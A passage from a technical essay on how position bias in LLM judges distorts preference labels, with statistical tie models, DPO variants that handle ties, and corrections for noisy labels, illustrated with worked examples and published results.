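There is a good reason for it. Verdicts on pairs that flip are often no better than guesses, as Shaik and colleagues found, so removing them raises the average accuracy of the labels. But the remaining pairs no longer represent the requests the developer started with. In this invented dataset of 1,000 pairs, the judge cannot call ties:

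| Kind of pair | Before | Flip rate | After discarding flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one response breaks the rule | 600 (60%) | 10% | 540 (69%) |
| Both comply | 300 (30%) | 40% | 180 (23%) |
| The rule is unclear | 100 (10%) | 40% | 60 (8%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 22% | 780 |

Discarding the pairs whose winner changes with the order leaves 180 pairs in which both responses comply. These are a problem because the judge chose the same winner in both orders based on something other than compliance, such as tone. The discarded compliant pairs were those on which the judge had little preference.

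How many pairs the developer loses also depends on the judge. A judge that always reports its more probable option flips whenever its preference based on content is weaker than the advantage it gives to a slot. If the position effects in *BayesJudge* are in log-odds, discarding flips with DeepSeek V4 Flash removes only pairs in which the better response would win less than 53% of the time without the order effect. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the cutoff is 91%. Applying this rule to the same pairs could therefore leave nearly all of them with DeepSeek V4 Flash but only the flagrant cases with Claude Haiku 4.5.

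A model trained only on clear cases can become overconfident about close ones. Chen and colleagues trained a translation model with DPO on clear pairs and tested it on new pairs in which the two translations were nearly equal in quality. It usually gave one of the two a probability close to 1.

### The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models

Training can also treat a tie as an outcome of its own. The Bradley–Terry model leaves no room for ties, but two older extensions of it do. Write $\lambda_A=e^{r_A}$ and $\lambda_B=e^{r_B}$ for the strengths of the two responses, and $\Delta=r_A-r_B$ for the gap between their scores. In the model that Rao and Kupper published in 1967,

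$$P(\text{A wins})=\frac{\lambda_A}{\lambda_A+\nu\lambda_B}=\sigma(\Delta-\log\nu),$$

$$P(\text{tie})=\frac{(\nu^2-1)\,\lambda_A\lambda_B}{(\lambda_A+\nu\lambda_B)(\lambda_B+\nu\lambda_A)}.$$

In this model, the judge perceives the gap with random error and calls a tie if the perceived gap is smaller than a threshold, $\log\nu$. When $\nu=1$, the threshold is zero and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

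Davidson's 1970 model starts from a rule about odds. If A is twice as strong as B, A should win twice as often as B, whether or not the judge can also call a tie. Davidson then made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities, which gives

$$P(\text{A wins})=\frac{\lambda_A}{\lambda_A+\lambda_B+\delta\sqrt{\lambda_A\lambda_B}},$$

$$P(\text{tie})=\frac{\delta\sqrt{\lambda_A\lambda_B}}{\lambda_A+\lambda_B+\delta\sqrt{\lambda_A\lambda_B}}.$$

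*Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019) points out that two equally strong responses tie with probability $\delta/(2+\delta)$. Setting $\nu=3$ and $\delta=2$ makes equal responses tie half the time in both models, but the models' predictions diverge as the gap in strength grows.

| Score gap $\Delta$ | Ties, Rao–Kupper | Ties, Davidson | A's share of wins, Rao–Kupper | A's share of wins, Davidson |
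|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 42% | 47% | 81% | 73% |
| 2 | 25% | 39% | 94% | 88% |
| 4 | 5% | 21% | 99% | 98% |

In the last two columns, which leave out ties, Davidson's model gives the same figures as the Bradley–Terry model, while the Rao–Kupper threshold removes a larger share of the weaker response's wins than of the stronger one's. But with these settings, Davidson's model predicts a tie on a fifth of pairs with a gap of 4, which seems too many if one response is a flagrant violation.

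Davidson's model also gives some support to counting a tie as half a win. Firth and colleagues explain that fitting the model requires only the total number of ties and, for each item, its wins plus half its ties. If every pair of items is compared equally often, the ranking matches a league table with two points for a win and one for a tie.

The score gaps are a different matter. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model with half-wins produces a learned gap $\hat\Delta$ for which

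$$\sigma(\hat\Delta)=P(\text{A wins})+\tfrac12P(\text{tie}).$$

Giving each tie a random winner has the same effect on average. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) prove in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* that if the Rao–Kupper model is true, this always shrinks the gap, by at most $\log\frac{1+\nu^2}{2\nu}$. With $\nu=3$, that limit is 0.51, and a true gap of 2 becomes 1.61. If Davidson's model is true and $\delta=2$, the learned gap is exactly half the true one, so 2 becomes 1. The size of the error therefore depends on why the judge calls ties.

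A single tie parameter may not be enough in either model. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) fitted both models to Chatbot Arena votes in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* and got errors above 10% on ties. Letting the parameter vary with the pair of chatbots reduced the errors about a hundredfold. Policy labels may need a similar adjustment, because some rules produce more ties than others. Both models also assume that each response has one score. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) warns that if a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, fitting such scores to its verdicts can distort the ranking.

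### Estimating ties and order together

Neither model includes the order of the responses. Davidson and Beaver added it in 1977 by multiplying the strength of the first item by a constant, $\gamma$. With A first, the three outcomes have probabilities in the proportions

$$\text{A wins}:\text{B wins}:\text{tie}=\gamma\lambda_A:\lambda_B:\delta\sqrt{\lambda_A\lambda_B}.$$

When B is first, $\gamma$ multiplies $\lambda_B$ instead. Excluding ties, A's log-odds of winning are $\Delta+\log\gamma$ when it is first and $\Delta-\log\gamma$ when it is second. This is the earlier log-odds model with $b=\log\gamma$ and an extra outcome for ties.

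In sports, $\gamma$ represents home advantage. *Retrodictive Modelling of Modern Rugby Union* (Hamilton and Firth, 2021) uses a version that multiplies the home team's strength by a constant and divides the away team's by the same constant.

For two equally good responses with $b=0.75$ and $\delta=2$, the original version predicts that the first slot wins 41% of verdicts, the second wins 20% and 39% are ties. After estimating $\gamma$, the developer can set it to 1 to remove the order effect, which changes these proportions to 25%, 25% and 50%.

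In this model, a tie is a verdict the judge gave on a single order. A developer who merges the two orders and records every disagreement as a tie cannot fit this model, because the merged data no longer show which slot won.

*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) fits a related model to a language-model judge that compares two texts, such as cover letters, and names the features on which they differ. If the judge mentions a feature, the first text wins on that feature with probability $\sigma(\Delta+\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the position effect. A second formula models the probability that the judge mentions the feature at all, which rises with the size of the gap. If the judge doesn't mention a feature, that is therefore evidence, much like a tie, that the two texts are close on it. A policy judge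 could report on each part of a rule in the same way, which would show where two responses differ.

### DPO with ties

Standard DPO needs a winner in every pair. Chen and colleagues replaced the Bradley–Terry model inside DPO with each of the two tie models. In the Rao–Kupper version, writing $\Delta$ for the reward gap that DPO calculates from the two models' probabilities, the loss for a tied pair is, up to a constant,

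$$-\log\sigma(\Delta-\log\nu)-\log\sigma(-\Delta-\log\nu).$$

The loss for a tied pair is lowest at $\Delta=0$, so training pulls the two responses together. Ordinary DPO pushes the recorded winner up and the loser down, even if the choice of winner was arbitrary.

For Chinese-to-English translation, they generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity to a human translation. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For summaries of Reddit posts, they trained a model with DPO on all the data, then treated the pair with the smallest reward gap for each post as tied. These tied pairs made up about 15% of the total. They set $\nu=3$ and $\delta=2$.

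The table shows each method's best result across different penalty strengths. "Drift" is the KL divergence, a measure of how far training moved the model from the reference model. The summary figures are win rates against human-written summaries.

| Training | Translation score | Drift | Summary win rate | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 | 29.0 | 71.5% | 57.1 |
| DPO, tied pairs added with a winner | 66.6 | 18.2 | 69.5% | 70.7 |
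| Rao–Kupper version, ties added | 67.1 | 11.7 | 68.0% | 12.5 |
| Davidson version, ties added | 67.1 | 13.3 | 71.5% | 54.1 |

The first row leaves out one translation run that reached 67.7 by producing output three times as long as it should have been. In translation, both tie versions matched ordinary DPO with less than half the drift. The summarization results are less clear because there were only 256 test summaries, so each win rate has a standard error of about 3 points and the four best results are hard to tell apart. But the tie versions won 68% at a drift of about 12, while DPO on clear pairs won 64% at a drift of 10.

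Chen and colleagues reversed the winner and loser in every tied pair of summaries and trained ordinary DPO again. The win rate was 60.9%, compared with 58.6% before the reversal, so the recorded winners had been close to arbitrary. With the same penalty strength, the two versions of DPO that account for ties won 68.0% and 68.8%. A judge that sees a near tie in only one order supplies a similarly arbitrary label.

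The tie versions were also better at recognizing close pairs. On new translations, the Rao–Kupper version correctly identified 71.7% of tied pairs, compared with 33.1% for the model trained only on clear pairs. The tradeoff was lower accuracy on the clear pairs, at 74.5% compared with 87.1%.

Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, tested a similar Rao–Kupper loss on general chat data. They drew 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 had scored each response, and counted equal scores as ties. In one tied pair, both responses correctly said that Ninette de Valois was a ballet dancer and scored 8.5, yet a widely used version of the dataset records one as the winner. The table shows how often Mistral-7B, trained with each method, favored the right response in new pairs without ties.

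| Training data | DPO | TODO |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, no ties | 76.4% | 77.2% |
| UltraFeedback, 20% ties | 75.0% | 76.4% |
| Chatbot Arena, no ties | 77.5% | 76.8% |
| Chatbot Arena, 17% ties | 76.3% | 78.5% |

TODO beat DPO whenever the data contained ties, but adding ties lowered TODO's accuracy on UltraFeedback and raised it on Chatbot Arena. The UltraFeedback test had 1,500 pairs, so differences of about a point could be due to chance. The results support using a loss that handles ties when a dataset already has them, but they are weaker evidence for adding ties to a dataset that has none.

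Liu and colleagues used Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B to label ties in a dialogue dataset from Anthropic, asking each model whether the two responses in a pair were equally good. Of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama marked 847 as ties and Qwen marked 3,553. A model trained with the Rao–Kupper loss did better against one trained with ordinary DPO as the share of ties in the training data rose. The advantage was smaller with Qwen's ties, perhaps because Qwen labeled too many pairs as ties.

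All three experiments omit an obvious baseline, ordinary DPO with a soft label of 0.5 on each tied pair. That loss is also lowest when the gap is zero. For small gaps, with $\nu=3$ and $\delta=2$, the Rao–Kupper loss pulls the responses together 1.5 times as strongly as the soft label does, and the Davidson loss pulls them together half as strongly. Some of the reported gains may therefore come simply from no longer training on arbitrary winners. *RENEW* (2026) compared labels of 0.5 with discarding ties, though for models that predict what happens in simple games and puzzles. The differences were small and inconsistent.

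These experiments identified ties by similar scores, small reward gaps or a direct question, and none used disagreement between the two orders. Applying a tie loss to every flip would be riskier. In the medical example, it would train the assistant to treat the diagnosing response as no worse than the referring one, whereas the soft label of 0.58 would still slightly favor the referring response. A tie loss better suits pairs that people, or a reliable judge grading each response separately, have found equally compliant.

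*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) presents a method for choosing which ties to train on, where a tie is a pair of equally good responses that differ in something irrelevant, such as length. The method first trains a model on the original preferences, then selects the ties on which that model most strongly favors one response. The paper proves that, under a simplified statistical model of the ties, this choice gives the largest expected initial reduction in the trained model's reliance on irrelevant features. For policy labels, such ties would include pairs of compliant responses where the judge picks the friendlier one in both orders.

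## How order effects enter preference data and training

If a developer has each pair judged only once, a judge with position bias will mislabel some pairs because of the order of the responses. If the order is random, these errors affect both sources of responses at the same rate. If one source appears more often in one position, order is confounded with source, and position bias looks like a difference in quality between the sources.

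### Random order and confounded order

Suppose a developer has 1,000 pairs, each with an assistant's original response and a revised version. The judge picks the better response in 80% of the pairs. In the other 20%, it picks whichever response comes first, regardless of content. For simplicity, assume the revised response is better in 70% of the pairs in each group.

If the revised response always comes second, it wins only the pairs decided on content in its favor, which are 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of all pairs. If it always comes first, it also wins the 20% decided by position, for a total of 76%. If the order is random, it wins half of that 20%, for a total of 66%.

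| Order | Revised response wins | Wrong labels | Favoring the original | Favoring the revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision always second | 56% | 140 | 140 | 0 |
| Revision always first | 76% | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Random | 66% | 100 | 70 | 30 |

Putting the revision first produces the fewest wrong labels, but only because the judge favors the first response and the revision is more often the better one. All 60 errors favor the revision, so they exaggerate how much the revisions helped. In random order, the error rate is 10% whichever response is better (70 of 700 pairs and 30 of 300). When the same source always comes first, the error rate is 20% on pairs where the other source is better and zero on the rest.

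Random order doesn't recover the true 70% either, because a coin flip has replaced a fifth of the verdicts. It understates the revisions' benefit but can't make them look harmful, whereas confounded order can. If the first response won 40% of pairs because of its slot and the revision always came second, the revision would win only 42% of the time. With that order, the revisions lose their majority once the slot decides more than about 29% of pairs. Several judges have flip rates above that, though not all of them favor one slot consistently. Collecting more pairs in the same order would only make the estimate of the wrong win rate more precise.

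Response order can accidentally become confounded with a response's source or length. A program might always list the current assistant's response before the new one's, or sort candidates by length. When *MEDit-Bench* compared its judge with human raters, the human edit always came first.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) randomized the order in which a judge saw paired responses when building data to correct flaws in reward models. GPT-4o rewrote the worse response in each pair to add a feature that the reward model wrongly favored, and the judge checked that the untouched response was still better. If the untouched response had always come first, a judge that favored the first position would have approved too many pairs.

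### What a model can learn from the slot

A reward model that scores one response at a time isn't given the response's position in the comparison, so it can't learn to favor a position. But it can learn to favor any trait that correlates with position. For example, a reward model that can only distinguish revised responses from original ones would learn from correct labels to score revisions 0.85 higher, the log-odds of 70%. With position-biased labels, the gap would be 0.24 if the revision always came second, 1.15 if it always came first, and 0.66 if the order were random.

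Real reward models' scores depend on wording. If most revisions add advice to ask a pharmacist, as in the medical example, a reward model trained on comparisons that always list the revision second would score that advice too low. The assistant might then offer it less often, including on requests outside the comparison data. Testing the finished reward model for position bias would not reveal the cause.

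A pairwise judge, which receives both responses, can learn to choose a response by its position. Preference datasets usually store the winner and loser as "chosen" and "rejected", as does the test set *RewardBench* (2024). This is harmless for a reward model, because calculating its loss requires identifying the winner anyway. But if a developer trains a pairwise judge with the chosen response always in slot A, the judge can bring its loss close to zero by always answering "A".

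A milder imbalance also teaches a slot preference. Let $q$ be the share of training pairs with the winner in the first slot. Let $d$ be the log-odds, based only on the two texts, that the response now in the first slot is the winner. If placement depends only on which response won, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log\frac{P(\text{first wins})}{P(\text{second wins})}=d+\log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

The last term is a slot advantage, like $b$ in the earlier model. A judge that fits its training data well would learn an advantage of about 0.4 if winners came first 60% of the time, and 2.2 if they came first 90% of the time. At 100%, the advantage has no upper limit.

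Putting every chosen response first can also make a test of a judge misleading. According to *Reliability without Validity*, the standard program for loading RewardBench's pairs puts every chosen response in position A, although the benchmark's official script for testing judges randomizes the order. With the fixed order, a judge that always answers "A" gets a perfect score. The judge in the 1,000-pair example would also get a perfect score, compared with 80% if every chosen response came second and 90% in random order.

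Accuracy alone would not reveal the problem, but Cohen's kappa does. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement between the judge and the correct answers, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected from how often each answer occurs. If the correct answer is always "A" and the judge answers "A" for a fraction $a$ of the pairs, the observed agreement is $a$. The expected agreement is $1\times a+0\times(1-a)$, which is also $a$. Kappa is therefore zero however accurate the judge is, except when the judge always answers "A", which makes kappa undefined. After the researchers randomized the order, their judges' kappas ranged from 0.616 to 0.898.

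Randomizing response order takes a few lines of code and keeps a judge from learning to use position as a shortcut to the preferred response. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) puts the chosen response first or second with equal probability, both in the test pair and in the worked examples. A judge trained on randomly ordered pairs can still be sensitive to order. The *J1* judge trained this way changed 36.7% of its verdicts when the two responses were swapped.

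Training can also produce a slot preference that the developer did not expect. *Writing-Zero* (2025) trained a pairwise judge to supply rewards for writing tasks. After the first round of fine-tuning, the judge favored the second response, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored the first about 60% of the time. During reinforcement learning, the trained judge's average moved toward an even split, but the first slot's share of wins still varied from batch to batch. This variation shrank only when the researchers reweighted the training to counter position bias.

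### Experiments with flipped labels

Researchers usually study wrong labels by reversing the winner and loser in a random share of the pairs. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, worked out what DPO learns from such data. If A should beat B with probability $p$, and a share $\eta$ of the labels is reversed, the best-fitting model gives A a probability of

$$p'=p+(1-2p)\,\eta.$$

With $p=0.70$ and $\eta=0.10$, this gives 0.66, the same as the win rate for random order in the example. Confident predictions change the most. A prediction of 0.99 falls to 0.89, while one of 0.55 falls only to 0.54. The better response still has a win probability above 0.5 as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong.

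This helps explain why reward models can seem to tolerate a lot of noise. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained four kinds of reward model on four preference datasets and then reversed 30% of the labels. The table shows how much of its peak accuracy each model kept. HH-RLHF contains Anthropic's human comparisons, LMSYS contains Chatbot Arena votes, and SafeRLHF covers safety.

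| Dataset | OPT-350M | TinyLlama-1B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
| SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| LMSYS | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |

Shen and colleagues concluded that all four datasets were very robust to noise, but these percentages understate the damage because guessing alone gets half of the pairs right. Suppose the peak accuracy on HH-RLHF was 75%, close to what Lee and colleagues' reward models reached with human labels on Anthropic's data. Keeping 78.9% of that would leave Llama 2 7B with an accuracy of 59%, a loss of 16 of its 25 points above guessing.

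Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. In the same experiments, the models' probabilities moved toward 0.5 as the noise increased. With 30% of labels reversed, the formula above caps the probability at 0.70, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.85. When the gaps shrink, the penalty for drifting from the reference model has more influence in reinforcement learning, so the assistant changes less unless the developer lowers the penalty. On UltraFeedback, smaller gaps improved calibration, reducing the average difference between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 0.183 to 0.086.

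Wrong labels also differ in how much they influence training. In DPO, a pair's weight is $\sigma(g)$, where $g$ is the current model's reward for the recorded loser minus its reward for the recorded winner, so a pair gets more weight when its label contradicts the model's rewards. If the right response's reward is already higher by 2, a wrong label gets a weight of 0.88 and a right label gets 0.12. If it is higher by only 0.2, the weights are 0.55 and 0.45. A wrong label on a flagrant violation can therefore get about seven times the weight of a right one, while in a near tie the two weights are almost equal.

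An experiment that reverses 10% of labels at random could overstate the harm from a judge whose position bias mislabels 10% of pairs when response order is randomized. Random reversals put many wrong labels on clear pairs, where each does the most damage, while most errors from position bias fall on near ties. The experiment is also of little use for estimating the harm when order is confounded with the source of the responses, because the errors then shift one source's scores instead of shrinking all the score gaps.

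Liang and colleagues note that in preference data it doesn't matter if errors are more common for one label than the other, because swapping the two responses also swaps the label. This holds if the only labels are "first wins" and "second wins". Swapping doesn't help when errors favor original responses over revised ones, because it doesn't change which response was revised.

### The robust DPO correction

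If a developer knows how often labels are wrong, the loss can compensate. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every label has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of being reversed. They take the ordinary DPO loss for the recorded label, subtract a smaller multiple of the loss for the opposite label, and rescale:

$$L_{\text{robust}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L_{\text{recorded}}-\varepsilon\,L_{\text{opposite}}}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

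To see why this works, write $\ell_+$ for the loss with the right label and $\ell_-$ for the loss with the wrong one. The recorded label is right with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, so the numerator averages

$$(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)\ell_+-\varepsilon\ell_-\big]+\varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)\ell_--\varepsilon\ell_+\big]=(1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell_+.$$

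The terms for the wrong label cancel, and dividing by $1-2\varepsilon$ gives, on average, the same loss as clean labels. In the 1,000-pair example with random order, the same correction turns the recorded 66% back into (0.66 − 0.10)/0.80 = 70%.

Label smoothing, an older method, adds the second term instead of subtracting it, which amounts to giving every pair a soft label of $1-\varepsilon$. This keeps the model from becoming too confident in any single label, but it shrinks the score gaps further instead of restoring them.

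The correction requires more data. Chowdhury and colleagues show that if a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels are wrong, robust DPO needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as ordinary DPO with clean labels. That is 1.6 times as many if 10% of labels are wrong, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%.

One test of robust DPO trained GPT-2 Large to continue movie reviews in a positive tone, with 40% of the labels reversed and a separate sentiment model supplying the true reward. After 1,000 training steps, the average reward was 0.88 with ordinary DPO, 0.83 with label smoothing and 0.99 with robust DPO, which matched ordinary DPO on clean labels. On Anthropic's dialogue data, with an assumed error rate of 10%, robust DPO improved Llama 2 7B's win rate by 51.2% over the starting model, compared with 45.8% for ordinary DPO and 39.2% for label smoothing.

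The movie-review test left out the pairs that position bias affects most. To start with clean labels, Chowdhury and colleagues kept only pairs whose true rewards differed by more than 0.1, then reversed labels at random. The test shows that the correction works when its assumption holds and the pairs have a clear winner.

In practice, nobody knows the error rate exactly, so the paper suggests choosing it by cross-validation: trying several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out data. For position bias, the held-out labels need to come from people or from a judge that saw each pair in both orders. Labels from the same judge in the same confounded order would contain the same errors, so a wrong value could score best.

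### When errors cluster in near ties

Position bias makes some labels more likely to be wrong than others. If a judge always reports its more probable option, the order of the responses changes the label only when their content gives the judge a weak preference. When the order is random, position bias causes a 50% error rate on those pairs and no errors on the rest. An average error rate of 10% would therefore mean that a fifth of the pairs have random labels.

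The revised response is also less likely to be the better one in near ties. Suppose it is truly better in half of the pairs where the slot determines the label and in 75% of the others, which still makes it better in 70% of pairs overall. The next table shows the uniform correction applied to labels collected with the responses in random order.

| Group | Share of pairs | Revision truly better | Recorded wins | After correcting for 10% errors |
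|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot decides | 20% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Content decides | 80% | 75% | 75% | 81% |
| All pairs | 100% | 70% | 70% | 75% |

The recorded win rate is already right, even though 100 of the 1,000 labels are wrong, because the errors in the two directions cancel. So the correction makes the revisions look better than they are.

For very clear pairs, the correction gives a probability above 1. If a response wins 95% of the time and order causes none of its defeats, the corrected probability is (0.95 − 0.10)/0.80 = 1.06. No score gap can produce that value, so the training loss keeps pushing the scores apart. When order decides a pair, the recorded winner contains no information about quality, and adjusting the training loss cannot recover it. The developer needs new evidence, such as a second judgment in the other order or a person's verdict.

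Filtering has trouble with near ties too. The full ROPO method gives less weight to pairs whose labels strongly conflict with the model's predictions, and drops those with the highest loss. Liang and colleagues report that its win rate fell by at most 4% even when they reversed 40% of the labels. They also calculated how close a model must be to its final state before ordinary DPO's loss can separate right labels from wrong ones. With 30% of labels reversed, the model's probabilities must be within 4 percentage points of their final values for pairs in which the better response should win 60% of the time. By the same formula, 18 points is close enough when the better response should win 95% of the time. Filtering by loss is therefore most useful for wrong labels on clear pairs, and position bias seldom produces those.

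More recent work lets the error rate vary between examples. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) criticize methods that assume uniform noise, since complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. They ran Cleanlab, a tool that looks for suspicious labels, on five public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39.0% in HH-RLHF and 47.8% in SHP. These are suspected errors, and a flag on a near tie may only mean that the label is hard to predict.

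Pan and colleagues' method, SelectiveRM, trains a reward model on scores for individual responses. It matches recorded scores to the model's predictions for similar texts, but only for a chosen fraction of the data. Examples whose scores conflict with those of similar texts tend to stay unmatched, so they don't affect that step of training. They report that SelectiveRM beat existing methods for handling noisy labels.

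A version of SelectiveRM adapted to pairs might catch some order errors when responses are shown in random order, because similar near ties would have conflicting labels. Errors from confounded order would be harder to catch. If the judge always favored the original response in near ties, the wrong labels would agree with one another, and the method could treat them as a real preference.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) has a design that could show how much it matters which pairs are mislabeled. It trains reward models on 160,800 HH-RLHF pairs after reversing up to half of the labels at random. In two further conditions, it reverses only the labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest margins or the 30% with the smallest. The last condition is the closest to position bias, but it is harsher because reversing every label on near ties teaches the opposite preference, whereas position bias with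 random order would get about half of those labels wrong.

Graded labels can limit the damage from a wrong verdict on a near tie. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to train on verdicts such as "significantly better" and "slightly better". One existing method turns the four grades into soft labels of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65. A wrong label of 0.65 pushes the score gap only as far as 0.62 in the wrong direction, while a wrong hard label keeps widening the gap. The paper's own method learns from the data how large a score gap each grade represents, and the resulting reward models predicted new grades to within one level about 85% of the time. Graded labels reduce the harm from order errors only if the judge reports a slight preference when the responses are close. A judge that strongly favors the first position might call whichever response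 comes first significantly better in both orders.

A small set of human labels is a more general remedy because the developer doesn't need to know what caused the errors. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) points out that DPO's loss is biased when AI labels differ systematically from human ones. It corrects the loss with a smaller human-labeled dataset and adjusts for differences between the responses in that dataset and those in the AI-labeled one.

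Suppose the revised response always comes second, and the judge prefers it in 56% of pairs. People then label 500 of the pairs and prefer the revision in 70%, while the judge still prefers it in 56% of them. The developer can add the 14-point difference to the judge's win rate on the full dataset. The standard error of that difference is about 1.6 points. The judge must see the responses in the same order in the 500 pairs as in the rest of the data, or the difference will not measure the error that needs correcting.

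*ABC-Align* (2026), which also combines a small human-labeled set with many AI labels, tests reward models on both uniform and structured label errors. In the main experiment, human labels cover 1%, 5% or 10% of the data, and the researchers simulate the remaining labels by randomly reversing 5%, 10% or 20% of the correct ones. In a further test, a real AI labeler disagrees with people mainly over the style of the responses. Confounded order is closer to this second test if revised and original responses differ in style.

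### Labels from a smaller labeler

Lee and colleagues came close to measuring how a biased labeler affects training. They had two versions of PaLM 2 label Reddit summaries, trained reward models on those labels, and then used the reward models to train assistants.

| | Smallest PaLM 2 | Largest PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same slot preferred in both orders | 56% | 18% |
| Labels agree with people | 62.7% | 78.0% |
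| Reward model's accuracy | 66.4% | 74.2% |
| Assistant's win rate over its starting model | 68% | 71% |
| The same, adjusted for summary length | 59% | 59% |

The 7.8-point gap in reward-model accuracy should not be attributed to position bias. The smaller labeler is a weaker model in general and would probably make more mistakes even if order had no effect. Lee and colleagues also averaged each label over both orders, which canceled much of the position bias before training.

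Position bias could still have contributed by making the labels less informative. Both labelers wrote their reasoning before choosing, which tends to push probabilities close to 0 or 1. If that happened here, a pair whose preference reversed when the responses were swapped would average near 0.5 and provide little training signal for the reward model. The smaller labeler would have given strong labels to about 44% of pairs, compared with 82% for the larger one.

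The gap was also smaller between the finished assistants. Their win rates of 68% and 71% were not significantly different, and the difference disappeared after the adjustment for length. In another comparison, a simple labeling prompt produced a reward model with 77.9% accuracy, and a detailed prompt with written reasoning produced one with 74.2%. Yet people preferred summaries from the assistant trained with the less accurate reward model 59% of the time. A drop in reward-model accuracy therefore does not reliably predict how much worse the assistant will be.

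Lee and colleagues also trained an assistant without pairwise comparisons. The smallest PaLM 2 scored each summary on its own from 1 to 10, and they used those scores directly as the reward during reinforcement learning. People preferred this assistant's summaries 60% of the time over those from the assistant trained on the same labeler's pairwise labels. Scoring summaries separately avoids order effects, but Lee and colleagues suggest other reasons for the improvement: no separate reward model had to imitate the labeler, and the reward did not go out of date as the assistant's writing changed.

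None of these training studies compares order-corrected labels with uncorrected ones while keeping everything else the same. To do so, a developer could take one set of original and revised responses and one judge with a known slot preference, then train the same reward model on five versions of the labels:

- the revision always first
- the revision always second
- one random order per pair
- the average of both orders
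- the labels people gave, with as many random reversals as random order produced errors

The last version would show whether it matters that order errors cluster in near ties. Each version would need several training runs, because reward models trained on identical labels can also differ. People would label a separate test set, and the developer would report accuracy separately for near ties and clear pairs, along with the average score gap between revised and original responses. If the arithmetic above is right, the two fixed orders should move that gap in opposite directions, and random order should reduce accuracy mostly on near ties. Averaging takes twice as many calls to the judge, so a fair comparison would also include random order on twice as many pairs.
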